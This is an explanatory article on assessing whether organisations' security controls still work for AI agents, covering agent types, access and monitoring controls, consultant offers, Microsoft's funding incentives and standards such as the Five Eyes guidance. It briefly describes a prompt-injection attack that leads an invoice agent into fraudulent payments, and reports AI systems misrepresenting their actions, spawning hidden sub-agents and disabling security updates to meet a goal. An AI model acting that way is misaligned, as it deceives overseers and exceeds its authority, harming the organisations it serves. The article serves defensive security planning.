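# Security assessments of existing controls before AI agents are deployed

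## What do these assessments examine?

Organisations protect their computer systems with controls, which are technical or organisational measures that prevent, detect or limit a security failure. Most office controls were developed for employees, who sign in, hold a job and open files one at a time. An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps, using tools and data, to reach a goal. Before an organisation lets AI agents into the same systems, it may hire consultants to find out which controls will still work. The consultants report a gap when the evidence does not show that a control achieves everything it must for agents.

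These assessments rest on the claim that organisations cannot assume an environment designed around human workers will secure AI agents. CDW, an American technology reseller, makes this claim in a marketing article, *Frontier Firms Need These 3 Security Capabilities* (2026). CDW has a commercial interest in the claim, since the article promotes Microsoft's security products and CDW's own assessments and workshops. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which have nothing to sell, make the milder claim in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that governance mechanisms for human actors "do not always translate effectively" to autonomous agents.

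The same agencies also advise organisations to manage agents within their established security frameworks, because an agent is still software that runs on ordinary machines and networks. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) likewise recommends extending existing identity systems rather than replacing them. If that advice is sound, many of an organisation's existing controls remain useful, and an assessor has to examine each one.

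### Three kinds of agent

Definitions of an agent differ mainly in how much independence they require. Microsoft counts any application that pursues a goal by reading its context, making decisions and acting through tools, with or without a person involved. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes systems that decide and act "with limited human supervision". It excludes from its project any system that only looks up documents and feeds them to a model for an answer. A consultant might well include such a system, since it reads company data with somebody's permissions. Under an executive order of September 2026, US federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so NIST's newer pages refer to "SI agents".

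Assessors treat three kinds of agent differently, because each kind gets its permissions from a different place.

An assistant works for a signed-in user, often through a chat window. It has delegated access, meaning it acts on the user's behalf and within that user's permissions. An identity system issues an access token, a digital pass that the assistant presents to each service it uses. The token names the user as the subject and the agent as the actor, so the service can identify both.

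A stand-alone agent runs on its own account with no user present. It might monitor network logs or process records overnight. Its token identifies only the agent, and an administrator has to approve its permissions. Microsoft describes the typical scope of these permissions as broad and tenant-wide, where a tenant is one organisation's own space in a shared cloud service. For stand-alone agents that also need a mailbox or a place in a team chat, Microsoft offers a paired user account, with which the agent works "essentially as a digital worker".

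An orchestrator hands parts of its task to other agents, and may create those agents itself. The Coalition for Secure AI asks that permissions shrink at each handover and never exceed those of whoever delegated the task, and that withdrawing a permission at one point should cancel everything further down the chain. It also lists a failure that no check on a single agent would reveal, in which two agents pass data or requests between them and together do something neither could do alone. NIST plans separate guidance for single-agent and multi-agent systems in its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project to adapt the US government's standard catalogue of security controls.

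Real products can fit more than one of these categories. Microsoft describes an agent that synchronises data every night under its own identity and answers users' questions by day under theirs. According to The Paypers, a trade publication, the OpenID Foundation found that current identity models cannot track agents that alternate in this way. An assessor therefore does better to classify each way an agent gets access than to classify the product as a whole.

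### One working day, done twice

Assessments usually sort controls into four families: identity, access, data and monitoring. An ordinary day for a clerk who pays suppliers' invoices shows what each does.

She first types a password and approves a prompt on her phone. This step, authentication, checks that she is who she claims to be. Because it requires two different kinds of proof, it is called multi-factor authentication, or MFA. The system may also confirm that the company manages her laptop. It then issues an access token, which her mail and file programs present for her.

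When an employee in accounts opens the supplier folder, the file service checks whether the access rights that came with her job allow it. This check is called authorisation. Good practice follows the principle of least privilege, which gives each person only the access their work requires. In practice, she can probably still open folders from a project she left three years ago, though she has never tried.

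A supplier's contract carries a sensitivity label, a marking such as "Confidential" that other software can read and act on. An employee mistakenly attaches the contract to an email addressed to someone outside the company. A data loss prevention rule, which detects sensitive content and blocks or records its movement, stops the message. An audit log records who did what and when. If the employee's account downloaded thousands of files at three in the morning, the log would trigger an alert and a security analyst would call her.

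Now the company gives the invoices to a stand-alone agent, which signs in without anyone typing a password or picking up a phone. Its software obtains a token with a stored credential, perhaps through a service account, which is an account for a program rather than a person. To match an invoice with an order, the agent searches mail, contracts and anything else its permissions cover, and it chooses where to look. It reads the confidential contract and copies a price into a summary. The assessor has to check whether the contract's label is also applied to the summary. The log shows thousands of reads at three in the morning, which may be normal for this agent, but the analyst has no one to call to ask about them.

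The Coalition for Secure AI describes a possible attack on an invoice agent with broad write access. The attacker uses prompt injection, placing text in material the agent reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. The agent then changes supplier records and starts fraudulent payments under a shared technical account that hides which program or person acted.

If the company had given the clerk an assistant instead, she would still sign in with her phone, so the identity controls would provide much of their usual protection. The weakness would be the forgotten project folders, which an assistant can search as easily as the current ones.

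### The assumptions about people

The clerk's controls depend on facts about her that nobody had reason to write down. Six of them fail, wholly or partly, for agents.

One assumption is that a person is present at sign-in and can respond to a challenge. The Coalition for Secure AI sums up the traditional approach as "authenticate once, trust for the session", which is tolerable when the same employee stays at the keyboard all day, but an agent can change its task and tools within one session. Microsoft warns that MFA and terms-of-use requirements fail if an organisation gives an agent a regular employee's account. NIST's *Back to the Future* describes it as common for staff to lend agents their own passwords. The sign-in check can then pass, but the organisation can no longer tell whether the employee or the agent acted.

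Many rules are also written for users on a device the organisation manages. In January 2026, Farooque's *Conditional Access for Agent Identities in Microsoft Entra* listed device checks among the many sign-in controls that did not apply to agents in Entra, Microsoft's identity service. According to Microsoft's *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies*, a device requirement can now apply to agents that have a user account and run on a managed machine, such as a cloud PC. An agent that runs directly in a cloud service has no device to check, so the same requirement would block it with no way to fix the problem. An assessor therefore has to ask where an agent runs to know whether a device requirement can work for it.

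Existing access controls are also built around stable jobs. Companies grant access when someone joins, change it when they move to another post and remove it when they leave. An agent may exist for only minutes, and Microsoft notes that automated workflows can create and destroy agents thousands of times a day. A clerk's job title also roughly predicts what access the clerk will need, but an agent has no good equivalent. Booth and colleagues asked the public how to set least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". NIST had no settled answer when it asked.

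People are also slow and mostly incurious, which has acted as an accidental control. CDW gives the example of an employee who has wrongly had access to personnel data for years, which nobody notices because the employee never opens the system. CDW also says agents are likely to reach out to every system they can access, but it offers no evidence for this strong claim. NIST says more cautiously that agents can far exceed human speed and scale, and that they may try several paths and use unexpected data when given broad instructions. Neither organization measures how often this happens. An assistant that searches only when its user asks a question should stray less than a stand-alone agent with a loose goal.

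Security models for human users assume that people will use judgement before acting on their permissions, according to ADAPT, an Australian advisory firm. For example, a clerk who opens a payroll file by accident can recognise that she should not be viewing it and close it. An organisation can restore human judgement by requiring a person to approve each step an agent takes, but NIST warns that people who face constant requests learn to click "allow" without reading them.

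Investigators can ask a clerk what she was doing, but an AI agent's actions are harder to explain. ASD's ACSC notes that an agent may act differently on identical prompts, that its decisions can be opaque, and that it may start secondary tasks or create sub-agents its operators cannot see. A model can generate an explanation of its behaviour on request, but the ACSC also warns that some AI systems have misrepresented their actions, so the explanation is weaker evidence than the log. Microsoft's approach is to assign each agent a sponsor, who is accountable for why it exists and how long it keeps its access, and an owner, who handles its technical operation and responds to incidents. They can explain the agent's purpose but may not know why it opened a particular file.

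### Gap assessments and their neighbours

Sellers use the names of security reviews loosely. CDW, for example, says that both its assessments and its envisioning workshops evaluate controls and identify gaps. A buyer can tell the main types apart by asking what question each review addresses and what evidence it produces.

| Review | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gap assessment | Which existing controls fall short of a stated standard for agents? | Settings, access lists and logs set against the standard, with ranked findings |
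| Envisioning workshop | Where are we now, what do we want, and in what order do we get there? | Participants' accounts of the current state, with an agreed target and plan |
| Audit | Did the organisation meet a fixed set of requirements? | Sampled records and an auditor's opinion |
| Penetration test | Can a skilled attacker break into this system? | Attacks that worked, and the weaknesses they used |
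| Red-team exercise | Can an adversary reach a chosen goal, and do the defenders notice? | A record of the attack and of what the defenders detected |

Microsoft's assessments and workshops can do very different things. One of its automated assessment checks searches 30 days of each agent's sign-in records for signs that users reach the agent through Microsoft's identity service. Finding none does not prove that the agent is open to everyone, so somebody has to inspect the agent's settings directly. Microsoft's *Design Conditional Access Posture for Agents*, a workshop exercise, asks participants to map how their agents get access and to plan rules for them. It does not enforce those rules, so completing it improves an organisation's plan but does not change its exposure.

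Audits have a different weakness in that their requirements can be out of date. A company could pass an audit whose requirements were written before AI agents were in use, and learn little about whether its controls would work for agents.

Penetration tests produce harder evidence, though the usual methods may not suit agents. Christian Schneider's *Agentic AI Security* argues that ordinary application tests follow known paths through a program, whereas an agent works out its path as it runs. Schneider, a consultant, sells an assessment that begins with workshops in which the client's team traces possible attacks through its systems and considers whether the defences would hold. He then delivers an inventory of the agents and a prioritised report. A simple single-agent system might take two or three days. Clients can add short attack simulations to test the defences directly, for instance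 by checking whether a filter catches a hidden instruction.

People who work on AI also use "red team" in a narrower sense. ASD's ACSC recommends red teaming to find loopholes and unintended behaviour in an agent, alongside sandbox testing before the agent goes live. Such an exercise may not test whether the company's security staff would notice an attack, so a buyer should ask which kind of red teaming the provider is offering.

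Penetration tests and red-team exercises need a system to attack, but a gap assessment can begin before the first agent exists because the permissions, labels and logs it inspects are already there. NIST similarly recommends that organisations preparing for agents conduct a "clear-eyed evaluation" of their current identity and access practices against existing standards.

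## How is an assessment or envisioning workshop run, and who pays for it?

An engagement usually begins with a call about scope and ends with a roadmap. In between, consultants may send a questionnaire, ask for documents, scan the client's systems, interview staff and lead a workshop. Many offers skip some of these stages, which affects how far a client can rely on the findings.

### From scoping call to roadmap

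Of Microsoft's engagements, the Zero Trust Workshop has the fullest public instructions. Zero Trust is an approach to security in which systems check every request for access, even from inside the company's network, and grant only the access needed. Its designers assume that an attacker has already got in. Microsoft's *Workshop Delivery Guide*, written for the consultants who run the workshop, begins with a 30-minute scoping call. The consultant and the client choose the subjects, agree who will attend and arrange a way to share files. The consultant also confirms that the client knows which Microsoft licences it holds.

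Who attends depends on the workshop's subject. For identity, Microsoft wants the people who manage accounts and sign-in, together with security operations, device management and application developers. For data, it wants information protection architects, compliance officers and the administrators of the mail and file systems. The chief information security officer and the IT director should come if they can. These lists include nobody from the departments that would use an agent, and this omission matters more for agents than for laptops. Bulletproof, a security consultancy, promises to tell a client's leaders who owns, sponsored and approved each agent, and who must answer for its failures. IT staff may not know these things about an invoice agent that the accounts department built for itself.

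Questionnaires and requests for evidence come next. Red River, which sells a general Zero Trust service for Amazon's cloud, uses a questionnaire to record a client's infrastructure and processes and rate their maturity. Questionnaires can cover matters that a scan would miss, such as whether a manager must approve each new agent, but the answers only show what staff believe. Records are better evidence. Bulletproof reviews the client's inventory of agents, their permissions and sign-in logs, and the workflow for approving them.

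An automated scan reads settings and activity directly from the client's systems. In Microsoft's version, the client runs the scan, which can take several hours in a large environment, and the consultant then explains the results. A scan can show that an agent has access to every mailbox, but consultants need interviews to find out whether someone approved this as an exception or forgot to remove it after a trial.

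In the workshop, the consultant leads the participants through a standard list of tasks and adapts it to the client's requirements and constraints. Microsoft estimates four hours for identity, three to six for devices and four for data, so a client that takes all three spends 11 to 14 hours in sessions. These estimates predate the workshop's AI section.

The client then receives the findings and the roadmap. AccountabilIT, another consultancy, delivers a report on security gaps with recommendations, a high-level roadmap and a presentation meant to help stakeholders agree on priorities. Microsoft's instructions end with a one-hour meeting in which the client gives feedback and the consultant identifies further workshops to deliver. This stage counts as successful when a survey is completed. The engagement therefore ends before anyone has to fix a gap, and a client that wants proof that the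 gaps were fixed should schedule a second scan.

### Microsoft's scan and workshop

Microsoft's scan, the Zero Trust Assessment, reads a tenant's configuration and activity and produces prioritised recommendations. According to Microsoft's *New tools and guidance*, from March 2026, it evaluates hundreds of controls. Microsoft based the tests partly on the work of NIST, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that publishes recommended settings, and partly on its own security programme and its customers' experience.

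The scan originally covered identity and devices. In March 2026, Microsoft added data and networks to the scan and an AI section to the workshop. Microsoft's *Advance Zero Trust for AI* announced scan checks for AI, security operations and infrastructure that June. For about three months, clients could therefore plan controls for agents in the workshop, but the scan had no matching AI checks.

A client can still end up in that position because Microsoft's instructions treat the scan as optional. Scan results show the consultant the status of some of the tasks on the list before the session starts. Without them, the participants have to say what is in place, and they may be wrong. A client that wants a gap assessment, not just a planning session, should insist on the scan.

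In March 2026 the workshop covered 700 security controls, which Microsoft arranged in 116 groups and 33 "swim lanes", or parallel tracks of work. According to Microsoft, the AI section evaluates how an organisation secures agent identities and access to AI, protects the data AI uses and generates, monitors AI use, and governs AI in line with its risk and compliance objectives.

In June Microsoft added a section on DevSecOps, the practice of building security into software development, with 91 tasks in 15 groups. Four of the tasks deal directly with AI-assisted programming and cover code governance, a list of permitted tools, data protection and the supply chain for AI systems. Microsoft also added guidance on AI memory, the information an agent keeps for later use. The company asks teams to treat this memory as a security boundary, track where its contents came from and give users control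 over it.

The workshop sorts tasks into three phases named First, Then and Next, so that foundational tasks come before the work that depends on them. For example, Conditional Access allows or blocks access according to identity, risk and other signals, and an organisation can write rules that admit only agents with a certain classification. Those rules will not work until somebody has classified the agents and the resources they use.

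The roadmap covers 12 to 24 months, so a company that plans to switch on its first agents next month can't finish it first. The phases put the work in order, but the client still has to decide which tasks must be complete before an agent goes live.

### The AI tasks

Before the June additions, Microsoft's public list for the AI section had 94 tasks. The table groups them by main purpose, though several could fit in more than one row.

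| Control family | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and inventory | 17 | Assign a sponsor and an owner to each agent |
| Access, networks and tools | 24 | Decide which outside tools agents may use |
| Data | 17 | Find and correct overshared files |
| Monitoring and response | 27 | Extend the monitoring of sign-in logs to agents |
| AI-specific filters, tests and compliance | 9 | Require red teaming of every new agent |

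By this count, 85 of the 94 tasks belong to the four families that organisations already use for their staff. Microsoft's list is therefore largely consistent with the Coalition for Secure AI's advice to extend existing systems rather than replace them. Monitoring and response has the most tasks, although the number of tasks in a family is a poor measure of how much risk it carries.

Microsoft rates 34 of the tasks as low-effort, 57 as medium-effort and three as high-effort. The three high-effort tasks are moving existing program accounts that behave like agents to agent identities, setting up a gateway to control AI traffic, and establishing continuous monitoring and remediation.

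Some tasks are rated low effort because they involve little work. Requiring red teaming for new agents is one of them, since it only involves setting a policy. Configuring the attack tool and repeating the tests are separate tasks with medium ratings. A team could therefore mark the requirement complete on its roadmap before anyone has attacked an agent. The length of the list also limits how closely a group can examine it. If an AI session lasted four hours, like the identity session, participants would have about two and a half minutes for each task.

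### What consultants offer

Several offers are built around two Microsoft products, Agent 365 and Microsoft 365 E7. Agent 365 is a service for registering, monitoring and controlling agents, which Microsoft released to commercial customers in May 2026. Microsoft's *security partner news* says the Microsoft 365 E7 licence combines the older E5 licence with Agent 365, the Copilot assistant and Entra Suite, a set of identity and network tools.

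The shortest offer is the *Microsoft Agent 365 Workshop*, a free two-hour session run by the consulting firm Slalom. Protiviti, a risk and compliance consultancy, sells a longer assessment that Microsoft describes on its partner blog. Bulletproof's *Microsoft Data Security Envisioning Workshop* includes an automated scan called the Data Security Check. Advania's Zero Trust engagement, a broader review that is not specific to agents, takes six weeks. Outside Microsoft's programme, Christian Schneider offers an assessment with optional attack simulations.

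| Offer | Length and method | Deliverable |
|---|---|---|
| Slalom | Two hours; an overview of Agent 365, licences and governance | An approach to the gaps between E5 and E7; a detailed roadmap costs extra |
| Protiviti | Several stages; agent inventory, risk assessment, technical workshops and a pilot | Governance baselines and a roadmap |
| Bulletproof | Automated scan of mail, shared documents and user behaviour, with optional modules | A report on findings, with recommendations and next steps |
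| Advania | Six weeks; a review of the client's overall security | A phased roadmap and a first set of actions |
| Christian Schneider | Two or three days for a simple system; workshops that trace possible attacks, with optional simulations | An agent inventory and a prioritised report |

Slalom's session covers eight topics, which leaves about 15 minutes for each. That is enough for a consultant to explain what agent management involves but leaves little time to examine a client's settings, so the session is closer to an introduction than a gap assessment. Slalom's paid follow-ups include a demonstration tailored to the client's environment, a proof of concept and a strategy session on governing agents.

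Protiviti's offer should produce more evidence because it starts by finding the agents that already exist. It does this with Microsoft's Agent 365, Entra for identity, Defender for detecting threats and Purview for protecting data. The later stages show how Agent 365 can be used to control agents centrally. A client would therefore have tried the product before receiving its roadmap.

Bulletproof's Data Security Check examines an organisation's files and its employees' behaviour. It can be useful before a company introduces an assistant, because the assistant will search whatever its user can open. Bulletproof has a separate engagement for agents, which reviews governance, identity and Microsoft's detection tools. That engagement also includes a threat model, a structured account of how an attack might happen. The model covers hidden instructions, excessive permissions, data leaks and misplaced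 trust between agents.

Of the offers in the table, only Schneider's includes attacks on the client's defences. For an agent that can move money or change records, the extra evidence from such a test is probably worth paying for.

### How Microsoft funds the work

A client may pay little or nothing for an assessment because Microsoft pays the consultant. Microsoft works through partners, separate companies that sell and install its products or advise on them. According to Microsoft's *Frontier Accelerate for Security*, the programme for the financial year that began in July 2026 offers partners incentives to "offset delivery costs" and trains their salespeople to sell Agent 365 and E7. Partners can deliver the Zero Trust Workshop through the programme's envisioning and proof-of-concept engagements. In a proof of concept, a partner sets up a product on a small scale so the client can see it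 work.

Microsoft is open about the commercial purpose of these engagements. Its *Establish a trusted & secure platform for AI* lists them within a "partner sales journey", and its *Frontier Accelerate for Copilot engagements* describes the equivalent work for Copilot and Agent 365 as "pre-sales". A sales formula that Microsoft published in October 2025 places envisioning workshops one step before "Win the deal".

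Partners qualify for the new funds with designations or specialisations, which are credentials that Microsoft awards, according to *FY27 Microsoft Incentive Changes*, written for resellers by the distributor Infinigate. In April 2026 Armour, a Microsoft community manager, told partners to obtain the Cloud Security specialisation to keep access to the cloud security envisioning workshop.

Payments vary by subject and change often. Microsoft's *3 Frontiers Playbook for Agentic AI Success in CSP* gave an earlier figure of up to $25,000 for an envisioning and proof-of-concept engagement on Copilot and Power Platform, Microsoft's tools for building simple applications. That is only a rough guide to what a security engagement might receive. On 1 October 2026, Microsoft changed its rates and reduced the number of security engagements a partner can have under way at once. Funding offered over the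 summer may no longer be available, and clients can check with their partner.

RYZE Partners' *Microsoft Is Scoring Your Incentive Work. A Failing Grade Locks You Out* (2026), a newsletter for partners, explains how Microsoft generally tracks results after a funded engagement. Microsoft sets a target for growth in the client's spending, licences or usage and follows progress for 12 months. The client should reach 25% of the target after three months, 50% after six, 75% after nine and all of it after a year. If fewer than 33% of a partner's engagements meet the standard, Microsoft stops accepting new claims from that partner until its rate recovers. Microsoft announced that these pauses would begin in November 2025 and listed security activities among the investments it measures.

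The threshold for security workshops is lower. Microsoft cut it from 33% to 15% in March 2026, so a partner with 20 completed workshops would need three successes instead of seven. The October changes also adjusted Microsoft's "expectations" of partners, so the threshold may have changed again.

A partner can earn more if the client goes on to install products. Microsoft's *Claiming for Security Usage Incentive* (2025) describes a scheme that, in a term ending in September 2025, paid partners for each additional user of certain security products. Microsoft counted only growth above the client's previous peak, and only up to the number of licences the client had paid for. In its worked example, usage rises from a peak of 350 people to 550, but the client has 500 licences, so the partner is paid for 150 users. Installing and configuring products qualified, but general advice did not. Under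 a separate scheme, Microsoft raised its payments in March 2026 to as much as $60,000 for partners who bring clients onto Sentinel, its system for analysing security logs.

### Whether the funding biases the findings

A consultant with these incentives has a reason to look for gaps that Microsoft's products can fill. Microsoft's *Secure AI Productivity engagements*, which covers a related programme, instructs partners to present solutions based on the Microsoft 365 E3 licence to address the gaps they identify. It lists helping clients "accelerate their time to purchase" as one of its objectives.

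How a consultant defines a gap can also determine the result in advance. Slalom offers to identify gaps between the capabilities of E5 and E7. By that measure, every organisation with E5 has a gap, even if it has secured its agents well with another company's tools. Microsoft's task list is broader, but all but about 20 of its 94 AI tasks name a Microsoft product or feature. Similarly, Red River matches its clients' environments to services from Amazon and Amazon's partners.

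Funding may also influence which organisations get an assessment. Microsoft defines the ideal workshop client as one with the intention and resources to deploy its security products. Microsoft's *[GTM] MCI performance requirement exception*, a suggestion posted on a partner forum, reports that some partners avoid these engagements because they fear a penalty if the client does not buy. RYZE Partners advise partners to judge a client's potential for growth before claiming funding. An organisation that is undecided about Microsoft's products might therefore find it harder to get a funded assessment, even if it has more to learn from one.

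The main reply is that the client can check the work. Microsoft publishes the task list, and the client runs the scan in its own tenant. If a consultant reports that 12 agents have no sponsor, an administrator can look them up. Many of the tasks, such as choosing an owner for each agent or agreeing which tools it may use, involve decisions rather than purchases. The scoring system also gives partners a reason to help with the installation rather than just deliver a report, although Microsoft measures growth in its own business, not the reduction in the client's risk.

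This reply is convincing on invented gaps but weaker on omissions, because a client cannot check a finding that the consultant never made. For example, a scan of a Microsoft tenant may reveal little about an agent that runs in another company's cloud.

It also does not settle whether the proposed remedy is the right one. If too many people can open a folder, the company could remove their access or buy a product that monitors the folder. Both would respond to the same accurate finding, but only the purchase would help the partner's sales record. Three of Microsoft's 94 tasks involve deploying its own AI agents, one to help manage data security and two to sort alerts, and all three use metered computing capacity. A client that wanted to know whether its environment was ready for agents could therefore receive a plan that includes deploying three more.

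To keep the finding separate from the sale, a client can run the scan before the consultant arrives and keep the original results. It can also include agents and data outside Microsoft's systems in the scope, and measure them against a vendor-neutral standard. For each gap, the report should state the requirement, the evidence and the likely harm before it names any product, and then give the best remedy available under the client's existing licences. For the most expensive recommendations, the client can pay a second firm, which would earn nothing from the sale, to review the evidence.

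Under the 2025 usage scheme, Microsoft required partners to tell US public-sector clients in writing what the partners might earn from Microsoft in connection with the products. Private companies can ask their consultant for the same disclosure before they agree to the scope.

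## What is a control measured against, and when is there a gap?

An assessor finds a gap by comparing a control with a requirement, so the choice of requirement affects the findings. Suppose a company reviews its employees' access every quarter and keeps signed records, but leaves its invoice agent out of the review. The company meets a requirement to review employees' access but fails a requirement to compare its list of approved agents with the agents actually running. Both findings are accurate, and a client who sees only the list of gaps can't tell which requirement the assessor used.

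### The Five Eyes guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is the government guidance that deals most directly with agents. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced it on 1 May 2026 with the National Security Agency (NSA) and partners from the other four countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (CISA, 2026).

The agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories. Privilege risks come from access that is too broad. In one of their examples, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a procurement agent and inherits the agent's power to approve payments. Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation sets up an agent, such as checking its permissions only when it starts. Behaviour risks include agents that reach a goal in a way nobody wanted. For instance, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security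 updates to avoid restarts. Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside components, through which one failure can spread. Accountability risks arise when, for example, several agents together wrongly approve a payment and nobody can work out which one caused the error.

The document contains more than 100 recommendations but sets no numerical thresholds. For example, it recommends that organisations audit changes to agents' privileges "regularly", which could mean every day or every year. Some recommendations, such as training agents in simulated environments, are mainly for developers, and a company that buys its agents can't carry them out. An assessor can ask the supplier for evidence of these instead of recording a gap in the client's controls.

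ASD's ACSC and its partners also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. On a strict reading, an agent that pays suppliers is a finding, however good its controls are. Yet the same document recommends that several agents and a person approve "high stakes actions", which would have little purpose if nobody gave agents such work. An assessor should agree with the client at the start whether the limit on tasks counts as a requirement.

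The appendix may be the most useful part for an organisation that has no agents yet. It lists what should be in place before deployment, including strong authentication, credentials that expire when a job is complete, and incident response plans that staff test regularly.

### NIST's unfinished work on agents

Federal agencies have to apply NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue of controls to their systems, and other organisations can choose to. NIST plans to adapt the catalogue to AI through control overlays. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, enhancements and guidance, which NIST derives by tailoring a baseline, a standard starting selection from the catalogue. An overlay for agents should therefore help an assessor decide which existing controls apply and how to interpret them when the account belongs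 to software.

NIST plans to publish the agent overlay last in a series of five, which it intends to finish in 2027. It originally aimed to publish a draft for one type of AI system early in the financial year that began in October 2025, but by January 2026 it had moved its target for the first drafts to June, according to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026). When NIST updated the project's page on 20 October 2026, it still listed the agent overlays as proposals. The only overlay text available to download was an outline for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications, so consultants could not yet measure agents against NIST's agent overlay.

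NIST's other projects on agents are also mostly at the consultation stage. In January 2026 its AI centre, then called CAISI, issued a request for information on securing agents, with responses due by 9 March. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) followed in February. Under this initiative, which does not itself impose requirements, NIST produces voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, supports open protocols for agents, and funds or conducts research on agent identity and security.

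The agent identity project began with the concept paper by Booth and colleagues, on which NIST (2026) invited comments until 2 April. The paper included basic questions, such as what counts as strong authentication for an agent and whether the details of an agent's identity should change with each task. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session on the project. In October the project's blog published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). In November, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". NIST had released a summary of the responses and an online resource hub, and was gathering views for a draft project description.

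NIST (2026) finalised related guidelines in September on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices. These are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. Actions directed by an attacker do not count as uninstructed, so a company that copied the definition into its response plan would need a separate entry for prompt injection.

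While this work continues, NIST points organisations to existing identity standards, which already support essentials such as tightly scoped tokens that work only with a particular service. A commenter on NIST's post objected that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. The existing standards are still useful, but an agent can satisfy them and still misuse access it legitimately holds, so an assessor needs other requirements to cover that case.

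### Industry, Singaporean and international standards

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published its *AI Controls Matrix* in July 2025. The matrix has 243 control objectives in 18 areas and builds on the Alliance's Cloud Controls Matrix. Assessors can use it as a checklist, although it covers AI systems in general, not agents specifically.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework asks organisations to limit an agent's risks in advance, keep people accountable, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. The *Addendum on Securing Agentic AI*, which the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore released for consultation in October 2025, is more technical. It recommends mapping an agent's workflow to see where risks enter, then choosing controls for those points.

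ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal reviews through which an organisation governs its AI systems. Independent bodies can certify that an organisation meets it. A certificate is evidence that the organisation has a working process for handling AI risks, but it does not show that a particular agent has only the access it needs. Detailed rules on access rights are in a separate information security standard, ISO/IEC 27001.

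| Document | Subject | Status | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guidance | Agents | Published May 2026 | Nobody |
| SP 800-53 | Security and privacy in general | Final | US federal agencies |
| NIST's agent overlays | SP 800-53 controls adapted to agents | Planned, with no draft on NIST's page in October 2026 | Nobody |
| *AI Controls Matrix* | AI systems | Published July 2025 | Nobody |
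| Singapore's governance framework | Agents | Published January 2026 | Nobody |
| Singapore's security addendum | Agents | Issued for consultation October 2025 | Nobody |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of AI | Final | Organisations that want the certificate |

A contract can make any of these binding. For example, if a large customer requires its suppliers to hold an ISO certificate, the assessor should treat that standard as compulsory even though no law requires it.

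Most organisations today can sensibly use an established catalogue such as SP 800-53 for general controls and the Five Eyes guidance for matters specific to agents. The assessment report should give the version and date of each, since a later assessment may find new gaps only because the standard has changed.

### One requirement, worded three ways

In a periodic access review, someone checks whether each account still needs its permissions and removes any it doesn't. SP 800-53 and the Cloud Controls Matrix both cover access reviews explicitly. The Five Eyes guidance has no requirement by that name, but two of its recommendations are similar.

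| Standard | What it asks for | Evidence an assessor could accept |
|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guidance | "Periodically reconcile the registry against the live set of agents"; log changes to identities and privileges and audit them regularly | The registry, a list of running agents from the same day, an explanation of any differences, and records of the audits |
| SP 800-53 | Review accounts at an interval the organisation sets; review the privileges of chosen classes of users and remove those no longer needed | The written interval, dated reviews, and proof that someone removed the surplus privileges |
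| Cloud Controls Matrix | Review users' access for least privilege and separation of duties, as often as the organisation's tolerance for risk requires | The reviewers' decisions, and a reason for the chosen interval |

Separation of duties means that no single account can complete a sensitive process, such as adding a supplier and then paying it. It is a useful test for an invoice agent, which may have taken over tasks that used to belong to two clerks. A reviewer who checked only whether the agent needed each permission could approve both and miss the danger of combining them.

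Organisations can also meet parts of SP 800-53 without looking closely at their agents. Its account reviews cover service accounts, so they should include any agent that runs on one. But the organisation decides which classes of users its privilege review covers. If it chose only employees and administrators, an assessor reading the wording literally might find no gap. An assessor using the Five Eyes wording would find the omission, because that wording starts from the agents that are running. However, a company could reconcile its registry perfectly without checking whether an approved agent still needed access to the payroll.

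None of the three gives a fixed interval, so a quarterly review could satisfy all of them and still miss an agent that existed for one afternoon. When a company creates many short-lived agents from a common template, the assessor should ask to see a review of the template's permissions, since the agents may be gone before anyone can check them.

### A four-way test

Once the requirement is clear, an assessor can place each control in one of four groups. The examples below are for a stand-alone agent that processes invoices.

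| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Works unchanged | The control achieves its purpose for the agent as it stands | Backups can restore supplier records that the agent has damaged, and the agent has no access to the backups |
| Works after adjustment | A change to its settings, scope or schedule would be enough | The quarterly access review covers only staff, but the company can add agents and name a reviewer for them |
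| Exists but fails for agents | The control depends on something the agent lacks, so a different mechanism has to do the job | Sign-in requires someone to approve a prompt on a phone |
| Absent | The organisation has nothing that serves the purpose | Nothing checks incoming invoices for hidden instructions to the agent |

The test works best when the assessor starts from the control's purpose rather than its name. The phone prompt is meant to ensure that a stolen password isn't enough to sign in. An agent can't answer a prompt, but a short-lived credential tied to the machine it runs on could serve a similar purpose. A company that already uses such credentials for its agents has no gap here, although an assessor following a checklist that requires phone prompts would report one.

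The verdict on a control can differ between kinds of agent. The phone prompt still works for an assistant but not for every agent, so a report that gives one company-wide verdict on "multi-factor authentication" will be wrong about some of the company's agents.

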